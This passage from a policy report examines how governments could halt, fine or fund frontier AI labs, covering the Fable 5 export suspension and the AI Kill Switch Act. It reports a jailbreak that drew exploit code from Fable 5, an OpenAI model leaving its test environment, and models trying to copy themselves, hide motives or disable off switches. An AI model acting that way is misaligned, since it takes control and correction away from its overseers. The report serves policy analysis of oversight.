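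They also have to cover rented chips and finished models. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres covered one form of renting. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that also restricted exports of unpublished weights for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Without such a rule, a company refused permission to use a model in California might copy the weights to a subsidiary abroad. A bipartisan bill on exports of advanced technology to high-risk buyers has been before the Senate Banking Committee since April (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

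Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the building of new data centres until the U.S. Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A moratorium alone might encourage companies to build abroad, so the bill would also restrict chip exports to countries without comparable protections. It would not stop a laboratory from renting space in an existing American data centre, so SSI could continue if it could outbid other customers.

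An agreement between governments would answer the objection more fully. MIRI researchers drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate precautions existed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in monitored facilities. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for conventional training. A more efficient method could still make the limit ineffective, so the draft would also restrict some research.

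Such an agreement lacks the political support it needs. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna has suggested a smaller step, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. The two governments could accept inspections without agreeing to stop building superintelligence, and inspectors would gain experience needed for any later ban.

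The threat of relocation is a stronger objection to an American ban than to a well-designed licence. A company that expects a licensing decision in 90 days has less reason to abandon its staff, investors and suppliers than one whose entire purpose has become illegal, as SSI's would under the Sanders-Casar bill. Congress would therefore need controls on chips and model weights in force before the ban began, because SSI could otherwise move its models and equipment abroad before the controls took effect.

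## Ordering corrections, fining and halting a project

A ban or a licence condition restrains a company only if an agency can act when the company ignores it. Officials may also discover a danger that no rule covers. In either case they need an order that a court will enforce, and they may have to issue it within hours, on incomplete evidence.

### From a finding of danger to an enforceable order

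The agency should start with a written finding that records what the model did, who observed it and what could happen next. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the order would cost if the agency turned out to be wrong. A halt is worth ordering if:

Chance of harm × size of harm > cost of the halt

In the earlier example of a training run on 40,000 rented chips, each idle day costs about $2.6 million. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. If a halt would prevent damage of that size, a 14-day halt costing $37 million makes sense when the chance of harm exceeds 3.7 per cent. A six-month halt would cost about $480 million, so the chance would have to exceed 48 per cent. A credible suspicion can therefore justify a two-week halt, but a six-month halt requires evidence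 that harm is about as likely as not.

The formula doesn't help with the largest harms, because someone who fears human extinction can use it to justify any halt, even if the risk is very small. Legislators should therefore also require specific evidence, such as a failed test or observed behaviour, before an agency can act.

If the danger is not urgent, the agency can send the company a draft order and give it a couple of weeks to respond. In an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors stop dangerous surface mining immediately because the operators could get a prompt hearing later.

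American mine-safety law is a useful model for halting a project and letting it resume. An inspector who finds an imminent danger orders people out of the affected area, but workers needed to remove the danger may stay. The order ends when an inspector finds that the danger is gone. An AI law could also make a halt order expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. During that time the company would repair the fault and an outside evaluator would repeat the test with new tasks. If the model passed, the agency would have to lift the order.

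### Choosing what to halt

| What the order halts | What the company can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Use and study existing models | Does not restrain a dangerous model that is already trained |
| Internal use | Train other models and store the weights | Officials may not notice a few hidden copies |
| Public access | Train models and use them internally | No effect on a company without customers, such as SSI |
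| The whole company | Only what the order exempts | May stop security and safety work as well |

Halting training is the easiest kind of halt to reverse. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, and resumed from saved copies of the model. Halting public access can do more damage, because a hospital or bank may depend on the model. An order halting a whole company should exempt the staff who protect the model's weights. It should also be brief, because unpaid researchers will soon take their knowledge to other laboratories.

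### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June Commerce ordered it by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the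 remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House adviser David Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

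Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Other laboratories could repeat those tests. The government's case is harder to check because, according to the Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

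Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026)). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic says the government's testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension was probably broader than the evidence justified.

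The case shows that the government can act against a frontier model very quickly. But there was no published test that Anthropic could pass to restore the model, so it had to negotiate. The order also covered foreign employees who might have helped to repair the fault. A rule like the one for mines would have exempted them. Officials can also ask for restraint without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

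### How far existing American law reaches

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these rules cover ordinary use of a model. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But Commerce excludes a program's machine-readable code from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though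 a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The House apparently saw a gap too, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, as Rozenshtein notes. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable 5 order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling.

Export controls would have a stronger legal basis if applied to model weights, but they still would not stop SSI's training. A licence requirement could prevent the company from sending weights to Tel Aviv or sharing them with foreign staff in Palo Alto who are not permanent residents. The remaining staff could continue the training run.

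The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, and can ask a federal court for an injunction while its case proceeds. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. But in an unfairness case the commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and SSI has no customers. The commission might have a case if SSI's model broke into other companies' systems, but hardly on the grounds that a training run might someday produce something dangerous.

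The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence of intentional damage. Prosecutors have to prove a person's state of mind, and a model doesn't legally count as a person. They could bring an ordinary case against an engineer who told a model to attack an outside server. But if the model left a test environment on its own, as OpenAI's did, they would struggle to show that anyone intended the intrusion.

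The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The government might argue that a foreign investor's stake in a laboratory is such an interest. But the law also protects "informational materials", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay considers it an even weaker basis than export law for the Fable 5 order. A president who acted without any statute would probably lose in court. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of steel mills even though the country was at war in Korea.

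For a purely American project that has harmed nobody, none of these powers gives officials a reliable way to stop training.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act sets out a clearer path for general-purpose models. Independent experts on the Commission's scientific panel can alert it to a possible risk. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the developer, which can offer binding commitments. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in Europe, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

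Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These powers are much better defined than the American ones. However, like the Commission's testing powers, they do not apply to SSI's unreleased research.

### The kill switch bill and other proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The draft text would require covered companies to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering, or shut it down completely. Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company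 would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

The department could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Incidents would include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage would also count.

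If the department issued an order at 9 a.m. on 1 March, the company would have until 9 a.m. on 3 March to ask for reconsideration, but asking would not suspend the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would have until 30 April to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last for months. Congress could fix this by adding the automatic expiry suggested above.

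The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but the sponsors should remove the doubt by making the bill cover any effect on outside systems.

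SSI would also fall outside the bill, which applies to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year and could perhaps widen them. SSI might still claim the exemption for non-commercial use, but its case would be weak because investors fund it to make a profit.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Next Web, the sponsors also cited the Fable 5 case, in which they thought Commerce had used export law "awkwardly". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a better objection in the *Reason* article. He expects companies to do only the minimum the government requires, which would create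 "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. It is still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as PolicyRisk summarises it, would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. Representative Trahan's November revision also provides for corrective orders, which normally require a company to fix a named fault by a set date. The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes an emergency authority too. Until the sponsors publish full texts, it will be unclear how long these orders could last or whether they would cover internal use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would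 reserve emergency action for imminent threats that existing safety standards do not address, and would require a court to review that action promptly.

### Fines against a company with $7 billion and no revenue

The table applies each penalty to the California company in the earlier examples. It assumes that one breach continues for a year.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Cost to the company | Share of its $7 billion |
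|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million | At least 5.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $365 million | Up to 5.2% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Nothing, because it has no revenue | 0% |
| EU AI Act, after a European release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to €15 million, or about $17 million | About 0.2% |
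| SB 53 (California) | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Nothing | 0% |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably nothing while it has no revenue | 0% |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, bill | Prison, fines, forfeiture, loss of authorisation | Possibly all the assets involved | Up to 100% |

The FRONTIER figure comes from a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). PolicyRisk adds that violating an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges. The dollar value of the EU fine assumes a euro is worth $1.15.

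Revenue-based penalties work much better against established companies. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter for a year, the EU cap would be about $2 billion. For the company without revenue, the cap would be less than a week's rent for its 40,000 chips. A cap based on assets or computing spending would close that gap.

The minimum fine in S. 2938, $1 million a day, is also small for this company. A year's interest on its $7 billion, at the 4 per cent assumed earlier, would cover 280 days of fines. The fine enforces only the testing programme, since the bill creates no power to halt training. If Congress attached the same minimum to a halt order, the company might pay only $1 million a day for disobeying, less than the $2.6 million a day it would lose on idle chips by obeying. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be higher, but it does not specify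 who would set the amount.

The kill switch bill's fines of $20 million a day would use up the $7 billion in 350 days if the company were covered. Even that might not deter it from defying an order. If defiance raised the chance of building a $1 trillion company by one percentage point, that would be worth $10 billion to investors, more than the company has to lose. A company might also dispute the fines, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud could demand a jury when the SEC sought civil penalties. The bill partly avoids this problem by also letting the attorney general sue in an ordinary federal court.

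A judge can increase a penalty until the company obeys. In 2023 a federal court imposed a fine on Twitter for missing the deadline on a search warrant, starting at $50,000 a day and doubling daily. Twitter complied after three days and owed $350,000. On the same schedule, total fines on the company in the example would exceed $7 billion on the eighteenth day. An agency that wants a company to obey within days should therefore seek a court order rather than rely on a flat daily fine.

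Personal penalties may deter executives more than fines, which come out of investors' money. The Sanders-Casar bill's maximum of 20 years in prison would apply to certain company decision-makers and to outsiders who recklessly broke the law, according to Tom's Guide. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. A wilful breach of American export controls already carries the same maximum sentence, but under the bill recklessness would be enough. That might make a cautious engineer refuse to run an experiment, but it might also make employees afraid to report one.

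### Copied weights and proof of compliance

A halt order does little if somebody has already copied the model. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it takes up 594 gigabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection could transfer it in about eight minutes. A dishonest company could therefore move a copy between receiving an order and obeying it. Semafor points out that the model might also resist by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling its off switch. It reports that developers have already caught models trying all three.

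An agency can reduce the risk by serving the order on the company and its cloud providers at the same time. The providers can block outgoing transfers while inspectors list every copy, backup and saved training state. A federal injunction also binds others who knowingly help a company evade it, so a data-centre owner who did so could face contempt.

Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a large training run has stopped. The 40,000 chips in the example would draw about 56 megawatts, so the electricity meter would show a sharp fall when the run ended. Internal use of a model is much harder to check. A model running on 100 of those chips would need about 0.14 megawatts, or 0.25 per cent of the site's load, which inspectors could easily mistake for normal variation. To check for internal use, they would need computer logs, network records and interviews with staff under oath.

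The kill switch bill would require a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it had obeyed the order, and accept an audit or inspection. Keeping the weights helps investigators and lets the company resume work if it wins its appeal, but it leaves a dangerous model for someone to steal. The agency could hold the only permitted copy in sealed storage, with the decryption key split between itself and the company. It should not order the weights destroyed until the company's appeals are over.

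## Funding a project with public money

A government that pays for part of a company's work can withhold the money until the company agrees to some of the inspection or restraint that an order would compel. But taxpayers then share the risk that the project fails or does harm.

### What investors would not pay for

Officials should first identify a public purpose that private investors would leave unfunded. Investors will usually fund a larger training run themselves. Nvidia and SSI reportedly agreed on a $5 billion investment within weeks, so SSI has little need for government money to buy chips. If there is a 90 per cent chance that investors would have paid for a run anyway, a $1 billion grant buys only $100 million of extra work on average and saves shareholders the other $900 million.

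Investors have less reason to pay for work that mainly benefits other people. A good test for deception helps every developer, including competitors of the company that designed it. Universities could check developers' claims if they could afford the computing. Defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service may cost a company more than it expects to lose from a theft, although the public could lose far more. If a laboratory goes bankrupt, somebody else has to pay to guard its unreleased models.

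Even a grant for safety research can free up a company's own money for chips. Suppose SSI planned to spend $50 million on safety research, and the government offers to pay for that research instead. SSI can then spend its own $50 million on chips for training. A contract could require the company to maintain its earlier level of safety spending, but SSI has not published what that level is.

### Six forms of support

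| Form | Cost to the government | Control | Public return | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The full award | Only what the conditions provide | New knowledge, and rights to use it if the contract includes them | The whole award |
| Publicly owned computing | Building, electricity and staff | High, because the operator can log or stop any run | A machine that many researchers can use | Most of the hardware's value within a few years |
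| Purchase contract | The agreed price | The specification | The product | Little, if payment follows delivery |
| Loan guarantee | Little at first | Conditions on the loan | Usually a fee | The guaranteed debt, less anything recovered |
| Equity stake | The price of the shares | Depends on votes and vetoes | Part of any profit | The whole investment |
| Government-run programme | All of the work | Highest | All of the results | All of the spending, plus responsibility for accidents |

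A purchase contract exposes taxpayers to the least risk. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that was still in trials, and would have owed nothing if regulators had rejected it. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a safe superintelligence, but officials could write one for a narrower product, such as a monitoring program that catches 99 of every 100 planted attempts by a model to hide its actions.

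Officials have unusual control over publicly owned computing because they run the machine. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. On the assumptions used earlier for SSI, it would take about a year and a half to perform 10^26 FLOP, even if nobody else used it, so it is much better suited to testing models than to competing with the companies that train the largest ones. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to provide the money separately.

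### Loan guarantees and the OpenAI backstop dispute

A government that guarantees a loan promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose it guarantees $10 billion of a laboratory's debt, the laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, and half of the debt would be recovered from the laboratory after a default. The government's expected cost is $1 billion, but it will actually pay either nothing or $5 billion.

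When a government lends to a private company, it can lose most of its money if the company fails but gain little if the company succeeds. The US Energy Department's loans to green technology companies show both outcomes. The department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra and lost most of the money after Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan ahead of schedule in 2013. The government collected interest from Tesla but no share of its later growth.

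On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" financing for the company's data centres. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". She withdrew the word "backstop" the same day and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025).

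The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that there were no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)). Sam Altman also wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025)).

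OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other public support. Senator Elizabeth Warren listed its requests in a letter of 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). OpenAI wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees. Altman said the guarantees he had discussed were for chip factories. That may explain the apparent contradiction, but a tax credit for data centres would still cost the public money.

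Warren wrote that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it earned. She suspected that the company was becoming so entangled with the economy that the government would have to rescue it. In her letter, she asked whether officials had met AI companies about a backstop and how taxpayers would share the benefits. If she becomes chair of the Banking Committee in January, she will be able to back those questions with the committee's subpoena power.

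Nvidia has since taken on the kind of risk Friar wanted the government to bear. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio, according to *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. That weakens the argument that such projects need a public guarantee. The government is still involved, because the Energy Department is leasing land at a former uranium enrichment site to the developer.

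### Equity stakes

If taxpayers may have to bear a company's losses, the government can ask for a share of its gains. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, at a cost of around $30 billion (Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). In the largest, it bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. It paid with grants already awarded to Intel, so it got shares for money it would otherwise have given away. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before Intel's share price fell, reducing its value to about $41 billion. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of these deal structures is untested.

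OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, and Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the government (PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026)).

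Owning shares gives a government a reason to protect the company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $70 billion. If an order to halt a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the government would lose $14 billion. The stake might not give the government much influence either, since the Intel deal included no seat on the board. Taxpayers would get a better bargain from shares that carry specific vetoes, such as over moving model weights abroad, and are held by an agency that plays no part in regulating the company.

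### The call for a Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

A government could instead lead the work itself. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made this the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people would call superintelligence.

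The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre firms, so private companies would have done much of the work. It also proposed giving AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under American defence procurement rules. A supplier must fill DX orders before its other orders, so Nvidia might have had to delay chips for SSI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the recommendation included no budget or safety conditions.

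In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on the whole of society. Apollo was also much easier to oversee because Congress debated its budget in public every year, whereas very few members knew what the Manhattan Project was for until the bombing of Hiroshima.

Congress has not created the programme that the commission wanted. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order also compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to science. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

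The US Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission and now describes the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", using the president's preferred name for AI. The projects are more modest than the phrase suggests. In October 2026 the department announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, for work such as designing enzymes and operating particle accelerators (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)). One award went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company that has not yet generated electricity, for a computer simulation of its test machine. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the department chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, or fewer than 6 per cent.

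About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models (FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD alone pledged more than $1 billion, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). Computing time is hard to value because a company can count it at list price even if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

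The Genesis Mission's 2027 budget is unsettled. Both chambers rejected a White House request to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three offices. For now, the department is operating at last year's funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December.

Genesis has grown while the government has cut other science. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $7.1 billion for its Office of Science, about 13 per cent less than in 2026, and makes AI a primary focus. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, interviewed Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist whose federal grant programme ended abruptly in January. He could then win Genesis money only because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes. Darío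 Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the initiative.

### British and European programmes

Britain funds both AI companies and research into controlling AI. In 2025 it announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI firms, partly by investing in them. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by its research agency ARIA, set out to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. Anthropic and Amazon are among the project's backers, so the institute needs to keep them out of decisions about who receives grants.

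The European Union has focused mostly on computing. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources. The Commission set aside €20 billion of that for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Each site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month on the earlier assumptions. If the EU allocated computing time by contract, it could require safety tests before a training run. The AI Act does not require such tests for unreleased research.

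### Nationalisation

S. 2938 would have the US Energy Department study nationalisation as one possible response if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The government would need another law to take over a company, and the constitution would require it to pay the owners fair compensation.

Buying a company could be extremely expensive. OpenAI's proposed valuation is 280 times the $5 billion that federal agencies have committed to Genesis. SSI would be cheaper at its last reported valuation of $32 billion, but a court might struggle to value a company whose worth depends almost entirely on a small chance of success. An official announcement that superintelligence seemed likely could also raise the price just before the purchase.

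If the government owned SSI's shares, it would control the company's chips, model weights and records, but the 50 or so employees could resign and take their ideas elsewhere. The government would also have to decide what to do with the research. If it continued the work, the project might be just as hard to control under public ownership. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, which suggests that a government programme can outlast the reason for starting it.

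The Energy Department could study less drastic options. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a "golden share", which let it veto decisions such as moving production abroad even though it had not bought the company. Congress could require a similar share in any laboratory that trains a model above a set size. It could also pass a law letting the government take temporary custody of a failed laboratory's models, which would protect the public without compensating shareholders for their losses.

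### Conditions on public money

Government contracts normally cover fraud and accounting, but a superintelligence project needs more specific terms.

| Condition | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Evaluator access | Evaluators chosen by the government may test any model the company trains, including unreleased ones. |
| Security | The company passes a break-in test before the first payment and tells the agency where it stores every copy of its weights. |
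| Publication | The company publishes its safety results within six months, including failures. Details that would help attackers go only to the agency. |
| Safety milestones | Each payment after the first depends on a test that both sides agreed in advance. |
| Rights over results | The government may use the research it paid for and share safety methods with other developers. |
| Audit | Auditors may inspect accounts and computing logs for any work that shares staff or chips with the funded project. |
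| Repayment | The company returns the money with interest if it breaks a condition or moves the work abroad. |

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to set rules on intellectual property, cybersecurity and the vetting of outside partners. MeriTalk reports that teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets rights to use them. That arrangement works well for an enzyme, but if a company invented a dangerous training method, the government could use the method without being able to stop the company from using it. A contract with a frontier laboratory should therefore let the government veto the company's use of such a method.

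The order requires a yearly report to the president on topics such as research results and partnerships, but not on safety incidents. It doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress. Those terms would be too weak for a project that trained frontier models.

Conditions should apply to the whole company where possible, because otherwise a company can avoid them by doing its riskiest work with private money. However, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not require American groups to adopt its views on prostitution in return for money to fight HIV. The government may define the programme it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. A condition about access to models or the security of weights is easier to defend because it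 concerns conduct rather than speech.

Repayment is the weakest of the conditions, since a failed laboratory has little left to return. The agency can protect itself by delaying payment or by taking a legal claim on the company's chips. The agency also has limited leverage over a rich company. An instalment of $250 million is about 2 per cent of the $12 billion that SSI may have raised, so SSI could decline it. The companies most eager to accept strict terms may be those that private investors have turned down.

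### A $1 billion award in four instalments

In this invented example, an agency promises a laboratory $1 billion in four equal payments of $250 million. The first payment is certain, and each later one has a 50 per cent chance of release if the agency released the one before it.

- **Second payment.** Specialists hired by the agency try to copy a dummy file of model weights and fail.
- **Third payment.** The laboratory predicts how a new model will score on a set of dangerous tasks, and the results fall within the predicted range.
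- **Fourth payment.** Staff shut down every copy of the model within an hour during an unannounced drill.

Expected spending = $250 million × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³) = $468.75 million

| Result | Chance | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the first milestone | 50% | $250 million |
| Fails the second | 25% | $500 million |
| Fails the third | 12.5% | $750 million |
| Passes all three | 12.5% | $1 billion |

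Instalments therefore cut expected spending by more than half, to about $469 million. They also give the agency three chances to stop before the project becomes more capable. But Congress needs to provide the full $1 billion at the start, because American law generally forbids agencies from promising money that Congress has not yet approved. If later payments depend on future budgets, a laboratory could meet every milestone and still lose its funding, as could happen to Genesis projects.

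NASA has used this method with speculative companies. In 2006 it promised SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler fixed payments for developing cargo spacecraft. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money its agreement required, and NASA ended the deal in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in 2012. The Energy Department also makes "go/no-go" decisions between phases of its small-business research grants, according to *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*.

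Deciding whether a laboratory has met an AI milestone takes more judgement than checking whether a capsule has reached the space station. The official who picked the laboratory should not make that decision, because stopping the money would look like admitting a mistake. A separate agency could assign and pay an outside evaluator, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, and publish the evaluator's findings.

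A laboratory could still game the milestones. If it has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test and may try five times, its chance of passing at least once is about 67 per cent. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts and require a record of each one. A laboratory could also predict a score between 0 and 100, which can never be wrong, so the agency has to limit how wide a predicted range can be. If such tricks raised the chance of each release of funds from 50 to 80 per cent, expected spending would rise to $738 million even though the model would be no safer.

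An agency should not tie milestone payments to the model's abilities. Paying for higher scores on hacking or research tasks rewards the laboratory for moving faster, and the laboratory may neglect safety work that doesn't earn a payment.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS more harmful or help them spread between mammals through the air. Scientists defended the work as a way to prepare for pandemics, while critics feared an accident could start one.

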